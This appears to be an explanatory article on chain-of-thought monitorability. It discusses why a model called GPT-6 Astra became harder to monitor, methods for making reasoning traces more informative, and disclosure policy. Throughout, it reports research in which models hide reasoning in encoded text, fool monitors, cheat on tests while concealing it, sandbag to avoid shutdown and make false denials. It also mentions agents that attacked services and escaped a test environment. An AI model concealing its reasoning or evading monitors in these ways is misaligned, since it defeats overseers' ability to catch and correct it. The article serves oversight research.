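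draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for this link and concludes that improvements in perplexity consistently make models better at working without a trace. The correlation is strong, but it has an obvious weakness as evidence of cause. Newer models tend to have lower perplexity, better data and different architectures all at once, so many things that improved together will correlate with one another. The post also argues that architectural changes, such as Astra's reported looping, can add to the effect.

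If the link holds, it is a problem for anyone who wants to keep traces monitorable. Developers could agree not to grade traces, or not to use many loops, and lose a little performance. But lower perplexity is the goal of pretraining, and no company is likely to give it up to make its models write out their reasoning.

The finding on reinforcement learning and the result from March can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. In March, such training reduced Olmo's control by a factor of ten, but that experiment trained a small model on mathematics, where the reward did not depend on the style of the trace. Leading models now also train on tasks that involve tools, other models and conversations with people. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the study, has argued that this increasingly mixes a model's reasoning with its communication. Developers have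 to supervise much of the communication, which blurs the line between text they grade and text they leave alone. A model that learns to write carefully for others may well become better at writing carefully in its trace.

Text written by models could have a similar effect, because a new model may inherit its predecessors' habit of tidying up their reasoning.

OpenAI's forecast that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent depends on the two abilities being reasonable guides to monitorability. Astra provides some support for this, since its traces became harder to monitor in ordinary tests while both abilities rose. But one model in which all three changed together can't show how closely they are connected.

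AISI has reached a similar view from its own testing. In May, it warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without intervention. In December, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening "faster than we anticipated".

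### Why did Astra become harder to monitor?

OpenAI's researchers mostly attribute the decline to general progress. Korbak credited a jump in intelligence rather than changes in architecture, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* reports. He also ruled out direct pressure on the trace. In its launch announcement, OpenAI attributed its adversarial test results to Astra's greater control over its reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems with fewer written steps.

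Critics think the change was too large and too sudden for this to explain it fully. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to predict that no-CoT horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the estimates for Astra are even roughly right, it got there several years early. Astra is a big improvement on Sol in other respects too, but critics doubt that it is years ahead of the trend in general ability.

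Korbak himself gave another reason for suspicion when he said that control over the trace had increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with OpenAI's earlier models. If more training used to reduce control and now increases it, something about the training or the model must have changed.

Architecture is one possible explanation for the ninefold increase in the horizon. Recurrent depth lets a model compute more between tokens, and Astra made some of its largest gains on tasks with many dependent steps, as one would expect from a deeper model. But Astra also improved on nearly everything else, and Pachocki's limit of twice GPT-4's depth makes this explanation unlikely unless a small increase in depth has a very large effect.

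Critics have also suggested that the training data may be responsible. The internet now contains many discussions of how AI companies read their models' traces, so a model could learn during pretraining that its traces will probably be read. This might change what the model writes, but it wouldn't make the model better at mathematics without a trace.

Unnoticed pressure also explains one change better than the other. Accidental grading or spillover from the output could have taught Astra to control its text, but neither explains the longer horizon very well, though pressure to write less might lead a model to do more in its activations. The two changes could easily have different causes.

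Developers make models more capable through better pretraining, new architectures and more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's November study links pretraining, reinforcement learning and some architectural changes to one or the other of the two abilities. That doesn't contradict Korbak's statement about Astra, but it makes it harder to treat general progress and specific design choices as rival explanations.

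The cause matters in practice because it affects whether OpenAI could undo the change without losing much performance. If a particular dataset or training task taught Astra to control its trace, OpenAI could remove that data or task from the next model's training. If OpenAI is right that the cause is better prediction of text, every developer will face the same problem as its models improve, so OpenAI's explanation is the more pessimistic one. The best way to find out would be to train otherwise identical models with and without each suspected cause, which outsiders can't do.

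Korbak said he was "deeply worried" by the trend, since OpenAI has no good substitute for reading traces. OpenAI has said it won't accept further losses in monitoring beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but Gizmodo points out that it hasn't explained how it would define the limit. A no-CoT horizon could be part of that definition. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how its models' horizons relate to their perplexity, as OpenAI has done. A developer knows a model's perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, so it could use this relationship to estimate how much the finished model will be able to do without writing, while it can still change the rest of the training.

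## Methods for making traces more informative

If traces become less informative as models improve, developers who want to keep them useful would have to change how a model produces its reasoning, or train it to put more of that reasoning into words, in addition to refusing to grade the traces.

### Answering subquestions separately

Ought split tasks into separate calls to a model so that people could supervise each one. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether this structure also makes written reasoning more faithful. In their main method, factored decomposition:

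1. The model reads the question and lists simpler subquestions.
2. It answers each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question.
3. It reads the answers, revises the list and repeats the process until it has what it needs.
4. It answers the original question with the help of the collected subquestions and answers.

One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. One call gave 1996 for The Shins and another gave 2004 for Paramore. If the user had added that they thought the answer was no, neither call would have seen this opinion, so the model couldn't have chosen a date to fit it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, chose a cosine value to fit a user's suggested answer.

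The researchers also tried a compromise in which the model writes and answers the subquestions in one continuous text. They tested the methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

| | Ordinary chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
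| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model scored 79.7%. Answering subquestions in separate contexts therefore kept only about a third of the accuracy gain from chain of thought. It also requires many more calls to the model, and some subquestions made no sense out of context.

The compromise lost almost no accuracy, and its answers depended more on the text. But the model gave in to the user's suggestion more often than with an ordinary chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues ranked the compromise as more faithful overall by averaging several measures, so their ranking is less useful to someone worried mainly about deference to users.

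Separate contexts make the trace match the computation more closely, mostly by reducing the effect of the user's suggestion, since the researchers never saw the model mention the suggestion under any method. The last call still includes the whole question, and the model can ignore subanswers that don't fit. The experiment used one model from 2023 and fairly short questions, so it is a poor guide to how much accuracy a current reasoning model would lose.

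### Separating the reasoner from the writer

Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed splitting the work between two models. A reasoner writes the trace, and a writer reads it and produces the answer that the user sees. Developers still grade the answer for tact and style, but only the writer's training uses those grades. The reasoner loses no points for how its trace sounds, so it can write bluntly that it plans to fake a test result.

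The proposal to give the reasoner and the writer separate parameters is a response to feedback spillover. A change that makes the writer more polite then no longer affects the reasoner. But the reasoner must also not be rewarded for the answer's style, which is hard to ensure when people judge the quality of the work by reading the answer.

The idea worked only some of the time in the small-model experiments on spillover. Research described by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, is more encouraging. It introduced two remedies for the two causes of spillover, and together they gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training.

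The split between reasoner and writer removes a reason for the model to tidy up its trace. But it doesn't make the answer depend more on the trace, and a reasoner can still rationalize a decision it has already made. The split could backfire if a developer later discarded the writer to save money and trained the reasoner to talk to users directly. By then the reasoner might have learned to think explicitly about how to get past graders, and the new training could remove those thoughts from the trace while leaving some of the skill intact.

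### Rewording the trace between steps

In paraphrasing, one model writes part of its reasoning, a second model rewrites it, and the first model continues from the new version. The rewriting is likely to remove anything the first model encoded in its exact choice of words. Earlier experiments used rewording to test for hidden information, but a developer can also leave the paraphraser in place as a safeguard.

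Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, trained models to encode intermediate steps in text so that a reader couldn't understand them. The hidden steps improved the models' performance, which showed that hidden reasoning is a real danger. Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited even their best encoding schemes to 3 bits of information per kilobyte of text.

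Three bits are enough to pick one of eight options, and a kilobyte is roughly 170 words of English. At three bits per kilobyte, a 5,000-word trace could still carry about 90 hidden bits. This is far too little for most long calculations, but one bit is enough to record whether a model has inferred that it is being watched.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) discusses using a paraphraser during training as well. If the model drifts into a private shorthand, the paraphraser will garble it and the model will do worse, so training should favour language that keeps its meaning when paraphrased. However, the paraphraser can also garble honest reasoning, and the model may learn a code that survives paraphrasing. Yohan Mathew and colleagues trained two models to exchange hidden messages through a paraphraser meant to block them, and with enough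 training the models succeeded. A developer could train with one paraphraser and deploy with a very different one, in the hope that the code would work only with the first.

Paraphrasing brings the trace closer to its plain meaning, but it can't restore anything the model left out. This limits its value for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which writes very little in its traces. That is a bigger problem for Astra than hidden reasoning, since OpenAI found no evidence that it can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text.

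### Training traces to predict the output

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Usman Anwar, Tim Bakker and two colleagues tried to make models include more of the missing information in their traces. They added a training stage based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here, it measures how much the trace helps someone who has read the prompt predict the output.

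For each prompt x, the model writes a group of traces, z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output, o₁ to oₙ. The researchers then calculate how likely the model would have been to produce each output after each of the traces. The reward for attempt i is

rᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [ln p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln (average of p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all n traces)]

A trace gets a high reward if its output is much more likely after that trace than after a typical trace for the same prompt. For example, a model might make four attempts at a programming task and cheat in one by copying the expected results into the program. Treating that program as a single token keeps the arithmetic simple. If the trace describes the cheating, the program might have a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the trace instead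 describes an honest solution much like the others, the program might have a probability of 0.3 after all four traces, and the reward is zero.

The researchers cap the reward so that the most informative quarter of traces in each group gain nothing by becoming more informative, which focuses training on the least informative traces. They also penalize the model if a given trace leads to different outputs than it did in the original model. Without this penalty, the model could raise its score by giving old words new meanings in a private code, for example by starting every trace that ends in cheating with "Hmm".

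The reward uses only the model's own probabilities, so developers don't have to define misbehaviour or label examples of it, which they couldn't do for problems they haven't thought of. When OpenAI penalized suspicious traces, the model learned to fool the monitor. Training with this reward avoids that problem because it doesn't use a monitor.

The researchers tested the method on three models whose traces had already deteriorated.

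| What damaged the traces | Measure | Damaged model | After the new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to write less | Completeness and legibility, out of 4 | 3.48 | About 3.66 |
| Reward for evading a monitor | Cheating that a monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Documents about monitoring | False denials that a monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The first model, GPT-OSS-120B, had learned to write shorter traces on science questions, and its score had fallen only slightly from 3.79. The new training recovered 56% of that drop and kept 80% of the token savings, but it recovered only 24% of the drop on competition mathematics. This is the weakest of the three results, because simply rewarding longer traces was competitive with the new method.

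The second was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to pass visible programming tests without solving the problem, and to hide this from a monitor. After the new training, its cheating rate fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share of honest solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Cheating that escaped the monitor fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%. When a model was rewarded for writing traces of the same length, the monitor still caught only 3.9% of its cheating.

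Most of this model's improvement in behaviour came from writing more traces of the kind that had already led to correct programs before the training. The researchers call this "replacement", and they distinguish it from "revelation", in which the model behaves as before but exposes its plan in the trace. Some revelation also occurred, since the monitor caught a larger share of the remaining cheating. Replacement is welcome, but if a developer uses the method to find out what a model was doing, the training may change the behaviour they wanted to study.

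Without the penalty for changing what a trace leads to, the monitor caught more of the remaining cheating (54.5%), but false alarms rose from 3.9% to 20.1% and honest solutions fell to 20.7%. Calculated from these averages, g-mean² is higher without the penalty, at 0.44 compared with 0.36. The researchers still had good reason to prefer the version with the penalty, because a monitor that flags a fifth of innocent work is nearly useless when misbehaviour is rare.

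The third model was a customer-support version of GPT-OSS-120B. Its training documents had taught it to conceal product defects, then stated that a monitor would read its traces and that it faced shutdown if caught. Although the documents contained no examples of hidden reasoning, the model began to disguise its strategy. The new training reduced false denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of conversations involving a defect, and the monitor caught nearly all the remaining denials.

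The method also improved traces that nobody had damaged. A small version of R1 received harmful requests, and monitors predicted from part of each trace whether the model would respond safely. On one set of requests, the better monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, even though the traces became shorter.

Some evidence suggests that the traces became more faithful as well as more useful. In the programming and customer-support models, cutting a trace short changed the outcome more than before, and the outputs matched the traces better. On the harmful requests, the traces had no more influence than before, but they were less misleading because fewer of them contained a plan to comply that the model then didn't follow.

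A more basic limitation is that the method rewards a trace for predicting the output, even if the trace gives the wrong reasons for it. In the earlier example, a hiring model rejects an applicant because of their name. A trace that cites a gap in employment and states that the applicant will be rejected predicts the output as well as one that cites the name, so it can receive the same reward. The method also does nothing directly to make traces legible.

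After accounting for length, the researchers found no meaningful increase in the first model's control over its trace, so the training apparently didn't teach it to manipulate what it writes. They don't know how well the gains would survive further training or determined attempts to evade a monitor. The method would also be harder to use on agents that take many steps, because scoring alternative continuations would take more and more compute.

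### Stopping the internal computation early

When the next token is easy to predict, a standard model can use its spare layers to prepare later parts of its answer without writing out that work. In a forum post, Karthik, Liza and colleagues propose a design that stops computing early on easy tokens. This leaves the model less room to work ahead in its activations, so it should have to write out more of its intermediate results.

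A smaller model with longer traces would also have less room for hidden work, but they argue that training it to the same level of ability would take far more computing power. They instead modify an existing model by adding a small component at every fifth layer that gives a probability of stopping there. If the model stops, it chooses the next token from the activations it has at that point. In the first stage of training, it learns to stop where its prediction already closely matches the one from the last layer. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to make it stop sooner:

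reward = task score − λ × average exit layer − β × departure from the original model

A developer who cares more about written reasoning than performance can choose a higher λ.

They tried the first stage on a version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, using 50 grade-school mathematics problems. They used GPT-5 to judge how coherent the results were.

| Setting | Computation saved, in layers | Coherence, out of 10 |
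|---|---|---|
| Stops most readily | 22.4% | 1.1 |
| Intermediate | 6.4% | 7.5 |
| Stops least readily | 4.6% | 8.5 |

The intermediate setting saves less than two of the 28 layers on an average token, which is unlikely to make the model write out much more of its reasoning. Karthik and colleagues were still developing the second stage and had not yet measured whether the traces became easier to monitor. The experiment shows that a model can learn when to stop, but not that it writes more of its reasoning as a result.

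If the method works, it would make traces more faithful, because more of the computation would pass through the text. However, the model can still use every layer on any token, so its opaque serial depth stays the same. It might use its full depth only on the few tokens where hidden computation is most useful. Stopping early also reduces the compute needed for each token, which could attract developers, although longer traces would offset some of that reduction.

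### Monitoring activations when the trace is thin

In Astra's system card, OpenAI names activation monitoring and confessions as possible ways to keep overseeing its models if traces become less useful, though neither method makes the trace itself more informative.

Activation monitoring usually relies on probes. In its experiments with harmful requests, *Monitorability Is Trainable* compares a probe directly with monitors that read the text. The probe used the activations at the end of a partial trace to predict whether the response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy was higher than the better text monitor's on all three sets of requests, by 4 to 8 percentage points before the mutual-information training and by 4 to 6 after it.

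This is encouraging, but a probe needs training examples of the behaviour it should detect, and it returns a score without an explanation. A person reading a trace can notice a kind of misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for. The probe's accuracy also rose from 71.4% to 80.2% on one set of requests when training made the traces more informative. Its performance may therefore depend partly on what the model writes, which would make it a less independent backup than it appears.

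### Confessions

A confession is a separate report that the model writes after its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce them. On request, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the report for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for cheating and receive more for admitting it.

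In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put incorrect word counts, such as "(12)", after its sentences to convince the grader. In its confession, it wrote that it had not followed the instruction.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that even when a model learns to fool the grader of its answers, confessing honestly is usually easier than fooling the grader of its confessions. If a false confession has a 50% chance of convincing the grader, an honest one earns more reward on average when its chance is higher than that. It often will be, because the model can point to exactly what it did wrong. They tested this by using the same weak grader for answers and confessions. As training went on, the grader got worse at spotting bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the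 model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in only 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases in which the model behaved well. When the model did misbehave, it confessed about 74% of the time, according to the blog post *OpenAI's Confessions Paper Has a Blind Spot. Here's What Fills It*. Both figures can be true. If the model misbehaves in 17 of 100 cases and confesses in 74% of those, between 4 and 5 cases go unreported. But 4.4% sounds much more impressive than a failure to confess in about a quarter of the cases that involve misbehaviour.

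Most missed cases seem to come from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model didn't detect. The blog post suggests using probes for these, which may help when the activations contain a sign of the error, but a model can also be wrong without any such sign.

Confessions can work even if the model wrote no trace, which is their main advantage as traces become shorter. The model can also draw on the activations from its original answer, which a separate monitor can't access. But a confession comes too late to prevent the action it describes, and it may not describe the computation correctly. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding two numbers by a method it hadn't used. A confession is more trustworthy when it concerns something a grader can check, such as the number of words in a sentence.

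Barak and colleagues also gave monitors a confession, either alongside the trace or instead of it. Confessions improved g-mean² on some tests, but on many others a monitor with a confession did worse than one with the trace. They considered this unsurprising, because confessions are about broken rules, while many of the tests involve detecting whether a hint influenced an answer. They also pointed out that a model may answer every question honestly and still leave out a problem nobody asked about.

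After confession training, the model became more likely to admit misbehaviour on most tests but apparently less likely to admit sandbagging. In most of the cases where it failed to confess to sandbagging, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it had done so to avoid a score that would stop its deployment. This omission is serious because motive distinguishes sandbagging from an honest mistake.

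## Who may see the traces, and what developers disclose

A developer can monitor its models using traces that nobody else reads. Outsiders who want to check a single answer, or the company's claims about how well it can monitor its models, depend on what it chooses to show them.

### Who can read what

| Reader | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Models anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1 |
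|---|---|---|
| Users and paying developers | At most a summary or selected details | The full trace, if they run the model themselves |
| Outside evaluators | Raw traces in some cases, on terms agreed with the company | The full trace, without asking |
| The developer's own staff | Raw traces | Raw traces, but not from copies that other people run |

Access is least settled for outside evaluators, and in each of the following cases the company decides whether to grant it. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read raw traces from the Hugging Face incident, but only for a set period. Davies and Bearman report that companies in a pilot risk assessment by METR shared internal models with it, including raw traces. Google DeepMind has said it may grant access to raw traces if this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic would "generally seek" to tell evaluators about a model's architecture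 if this is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that such information could easily leak.

Evaluators also need enough time. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but, according to the system card as quoted in the forum post *astra is hard to monitor*, couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent. OpenAI also doesn't offer the public a setting that turns off Astra's reasoning, because it doesn't consider this a worthwhile mode, so the outsiders who estimated Astra's no-CoT capability had to use a prompt that got it to answer immediately.

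Readers may not understand a trace even when they can see the raw text. When OpenAI published excerpts from the traces of misbehaving agents in October 2026, it printed "plain-language interpretations" next to them. Davies and Bearman presume it did so because the originals were hard to follow. Readers who can't understand the original have to trust the company's interpretation.

People who download a model can read every trace, but may know little about the training that shaped it. The forum post *open weight training practices and implications for cot* looks for signs of training pressure in the reports that developers of such models publish. In one case it found the details too sparse to tell what direct pressure the developer had put on the traces.

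### Reasons for withholding raw traces

When OpenAI launched o1 in 2024, it said it had hidden the raw trace after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company mainly wanted to protect the trace from "supervision pressure", and that preventing distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the text, was secondary.

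Suppose a model considers lying to a customer, decides against it and answers honestly. If the customer can read the trace, they may complain or post a screenshot. The company's quickest remedy is to train the model to write more pleasant traces, but OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) warns that penalizing "bad thoughts" makes models hide their intent. A company has less reason to make traces pleasant if only its staff and monitors read them.

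Developers also have a real commercial reason to withhold traces. Kahn reports that the US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of copying leading models, including their reasoning steps. And a trace can contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. For example, a model might work out how to make a poison before refusing to tell the user.

OpenAI's safety argument for secrecy conveniently matches its commercial interests, but people with less to gain also take the argument seriously. In the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues, who include academics and government researchers, noted that users who could see traces might notice problems and report them. They also worried that publication would push companies to make traces "look safe" for legal and reputational reasons. They did not recommend for or against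 publishing traces.

Secrecy removes only one source of pressure, however. OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally graded traces that they had kept from the public.

The reasons for secrecy are much weaker when the reader is a vetted evaluator. Someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement is less likely to pass traces to a rival, and probably won't push for the model's reasoning to be more polite. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend raw access only for "qualified third parties", such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. This seems to me a sensible compromise, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to know why a model rejected their application.

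### Requests from researchers and the industry's reply

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to do three things:

1. Develop standard tests of monitorability.
2. Publish the results in system cards, along with the methods and their limitations.
3. Take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

They gave examples of such decisions. A developer might release an earlier saved version of a model if monitorability falls during training, or explain in the system card why it adopted an architecture without a monitorable trace. Pachocki co-wrote the paper, as did researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

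The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies, published a similarly titled brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, in January 2026. It also recommends testing, publishing results and using monitorability scores in development decisions. It adds that developers should prefer not to train traces to "look nice", and should prefer architectures that need a written trace for long reasoning until researchers can learn as much by other means. The Forum declined to recommend publishing raw traces, for much the same reason as OpenAI.

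Both of these preferences apply only "all else equal", and the Forum allows other considerations to override its recommendations. All else is rarely equal in a commercial decision, since a new architecture is attractive because it is cheaper or more capable. The brief's example, a change that slightly improves capability but makes the trace much less legible, is an easy case. It gives little guidance on a change that greatly improves capability but makes monitoring moderately harder.

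In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability suite and the code for calculating g-mean². Anyone can now run these standard tests on a model they have downloaded, but testing a commercial model still requires access to its raw traces.

### Five conditions and five indicators

Davies and Bearman, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a list of what companies should report and examined what those companies had disclosed up to mid-October 2026. They treat monitoring as a chain of five conditions, so an accurate trace, for example, doesn't help a monitor if the trace isn't readable.

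| Condition | Indicator | What the developer would provide |
|---|---|---|
| The trace exists and complex reasoning needs it | Access | Raw traces and relevant details of the architecture, for qualified third parties |
| People can read it | Naturalness | Average legibility from 0 to 4, rated by a model whose ratings researchers have calibrated against people's |
| It reflects the computation | Faithfulness | Results of cue, perturbation and paraphrasing tests, before and after the later stages of training |
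| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitoring system |
| The trace adds something to the actions | Uplift | Monitor performance with actions only, the trace only, and both |

They chose these indicators from 21 candidates. Each candidate received a score from 1 to 5 for how informative it was, whether a method of measurement existed, whether outsiders could verify it, how easily developers could collect it, and how likely they were to agree to report it. The total was the sum of the five scores. Access to raw traces came out highest:

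5 + 5 + 5 + 3 + 4 = 22

Davies and Bearman call training pressure on the trace the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning. It got full marks for informativeness but only 12 points overall, because outsiders can't verify it and companies consider the details of their training highly sensitive. Davies and Bearman's framework would therefore show that traces had deteriorated, but often not why. It also doesn't require disclosures like those that OpenAI and Anthropic made about accidental grading.

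The scores are the judgement of the framework's designers. Davies assigned them, and Oliver Guest, his co-author on an earlier version, reviewed them. They then asked about ten researchers whether the top scores seemed reasonable. The scale defines only 1 and 5, so the difference between a 3 and a 4 is a matter of opinion. This matters because several choices were very close. Naturalness and uplift each tied with another candidate, and detection scored 19 points against 18 for reports of real incidents that escaped monitoring. Davies and Bearman describe the precise rankings as indicative. I doubt a different ranking would have produced a worse list, but one changed score could have put real incidents level with test results.

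### What the three companies report

Davies and Bearman found that no company fully reports all five indicators, but that each indicator has been reported by at least one company. They take this as evidence that reporting all five is feasible.

Their results only partly support this conclusion. They rated disclosure of uplift "full" at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of the other four indicators "partial" at all three. A partial rating typically means that a company tested only one area or method, published the results in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave only a summary. So companies have reported something about every indicator, but have reported only uplift in full.

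OpenAI was the first to include uplift in a standard release, with GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. Anthropic publishes unfaithful-reasoning scores from an automated audit. Google DeepMind rates legibility using the method Davies and Bearman propose, but doesn't systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports.

All three companies have also disclosed unfavorable findings about their own models. Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", though it found the traces legible and informative. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its trace than Mythos Preview when given the most effective prompt. OpenAI disclosed the decline in Astra's monitorability.

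Readers can't use these reports to rank the companies, because each company uses its own tasks and definitions. Davies and Bearman regret this, but their framework lets developers choose their own tests, partly to make the indicators harder to game and partly to allow for better methods. However, a company could choose a test on which its model happens to do well. An outsider with access to raw traces could run the same test on every model, which is a good reason to prioritize access. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the audit with evaluators inside the companies or an independent verification organization.

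### Legal duties and proposals for binding rules

In the European Union, developers may have to report on monitorability to a regulator. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, writes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the reporting Korbak and colleagues asked for into a filing with the European Commission's AI Office. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A filing could let officials ask questions that a company wouldn't answer in public, but filing alone doesn't give outside researchers anything to read.

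State laws in the United States require developers to report safety incidents. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. This gap is serious for traces because investigators may need them to explain an incident. Investigators could reconstruct the reasons for the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had kept the agents' records. A company that deleted its traces after a week could report the same incident but leave investigators with little more than a network log.

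O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize it. They begin with incidents from 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and, in May, the software service RubyGems, and Google's Gemini escaped from an outside company's test environment and hacked several firms. They call the Hugging Face attack a "conspiracy". The legal comparison is natural, since courts often need to know what someone intended, and traces are among the best evidence of what an agent was trying to do. Read strictly, their principle would have ruled out releasing Astra, which is more capable than its predecessor and harder to monitor.

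Other proposals are more specific. Davies and Bearman describe one from Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, who want developers to report the opaque serial depth of their models and have outsiders verify it. Each developer would also publish a policy on which architectures could harm monitoring and what evidence would rule out such harm. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind would require a developer that moves away from written reasoning to show that monitoring hasn't suffered. The developer couldn't go ahead just because nobody had yet shown any harm. They suggest that developers' commitments, or possibly regulation, could protect transparent architectures.

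In September 2025, before Astra's release, Delaney, Guest and Araujo argued in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading traces could become increasingly important for public safety and national security as people use AI for higher-stakes work. According to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Pachocki told reporters that by the time of Astra's release OpenAI was discussing "potential concrete standards" with outside organizations. In his essay a few days later, Pachocki called for widely mandated safety requirements for continued AI development, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

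### OpenAI's undefined limit

OpenAI has apparently still not defined how much more monitorability it will accept losing before it requires new ways to show that its models are aligned. Its other statements are similarly open-ended. In Astra's system card, OpenAI wrote that if monitorability declined in the same way in later generations, it would probably soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour, and that it remained committed to maintaining monitorability. *astra is hard to monitor* objects that the evidence should already have reduced OpenAI's confidence. In November, an OpenAI study called monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases (its arguments that a system is safe enough) and predicted that models would become harder to monitor through their traces.

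A useful limit would have to specify a test, the conditions under which OpenAI runs it, and a minimum score. The conditions matter because a model such as Astra could pass when it writes long traces and fail when it writes short ones.

OpenAI would also need to decide what to compare the score with. Suppose it allowed each new model to score up to 10% lower than the last. After five models, the score could have fallen to

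0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

of its original value without any model breaking the rule. A fixed minimum would prevent this, provided OpenAI didn't lower it when a promising model fell short. An outside body could hold OpenAI to the number more credibly than OpenAI itself could.

### Does disclosure keep traces readable?

Davies and Bearman argue mainly that disclosure lets researchers and governments respond before monitoring fails, and that it makes a decline embarrassing for the company responsible. Disclosure may also help with a coordination problem. A company that gives up some performance to keep its traces informative will worry that its rivals aren't doing the same, and regular reports would give it some assurance that they are.

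The Astra release offers some support for this. OpenAI's disclosure drew a lot of criticism, and US Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed Sam Altman about the model. OpenAI said it was investigating whether it could reverse the increase in Astra's control over its trace. Without the system card, outsiders would have had much less reason to demand a reversal.

OpenAI released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that reputational pressure alone may therefore not be enough. One release can't show how OpenAI would have behaved if it had expected to keep the results secret. It might have let monitorability fall further. Still, Astra was a good test of whether embarrassment would stop a release, because OpenAI knew about the decline beforehand and considered it serious.

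Disclosure could make matters worse. *astra is hard to monitor* raises the concern that if other companies believe OpenAI has given up on readable traces, they will see less reason for restraint and start a race to the bottom. Voluntary reporting can also penalize the company that tests most thoroughly. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of Astra's weaknesses and received most of the criticism, while a company with cruder tests might have found nothing to report.

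OpenAI arguably did much of what Korbak and colleagues had asked. It ran the tests, published the results, and weighed them against evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol. Their recommendations left the final decision to the developer, and so would the five indicators. Astra's control over its trace grew during reinforcement learning, so OpenAI could perhaps have released an earlier version, but that version would probably have been less capable. OpenAI drew some criticism for reporting the decline, but avoiding the decline might have meant selling a weaker model than its competitors did. A company is more likely to accept a weaker model if its competitors have to meet the same minimum standard.
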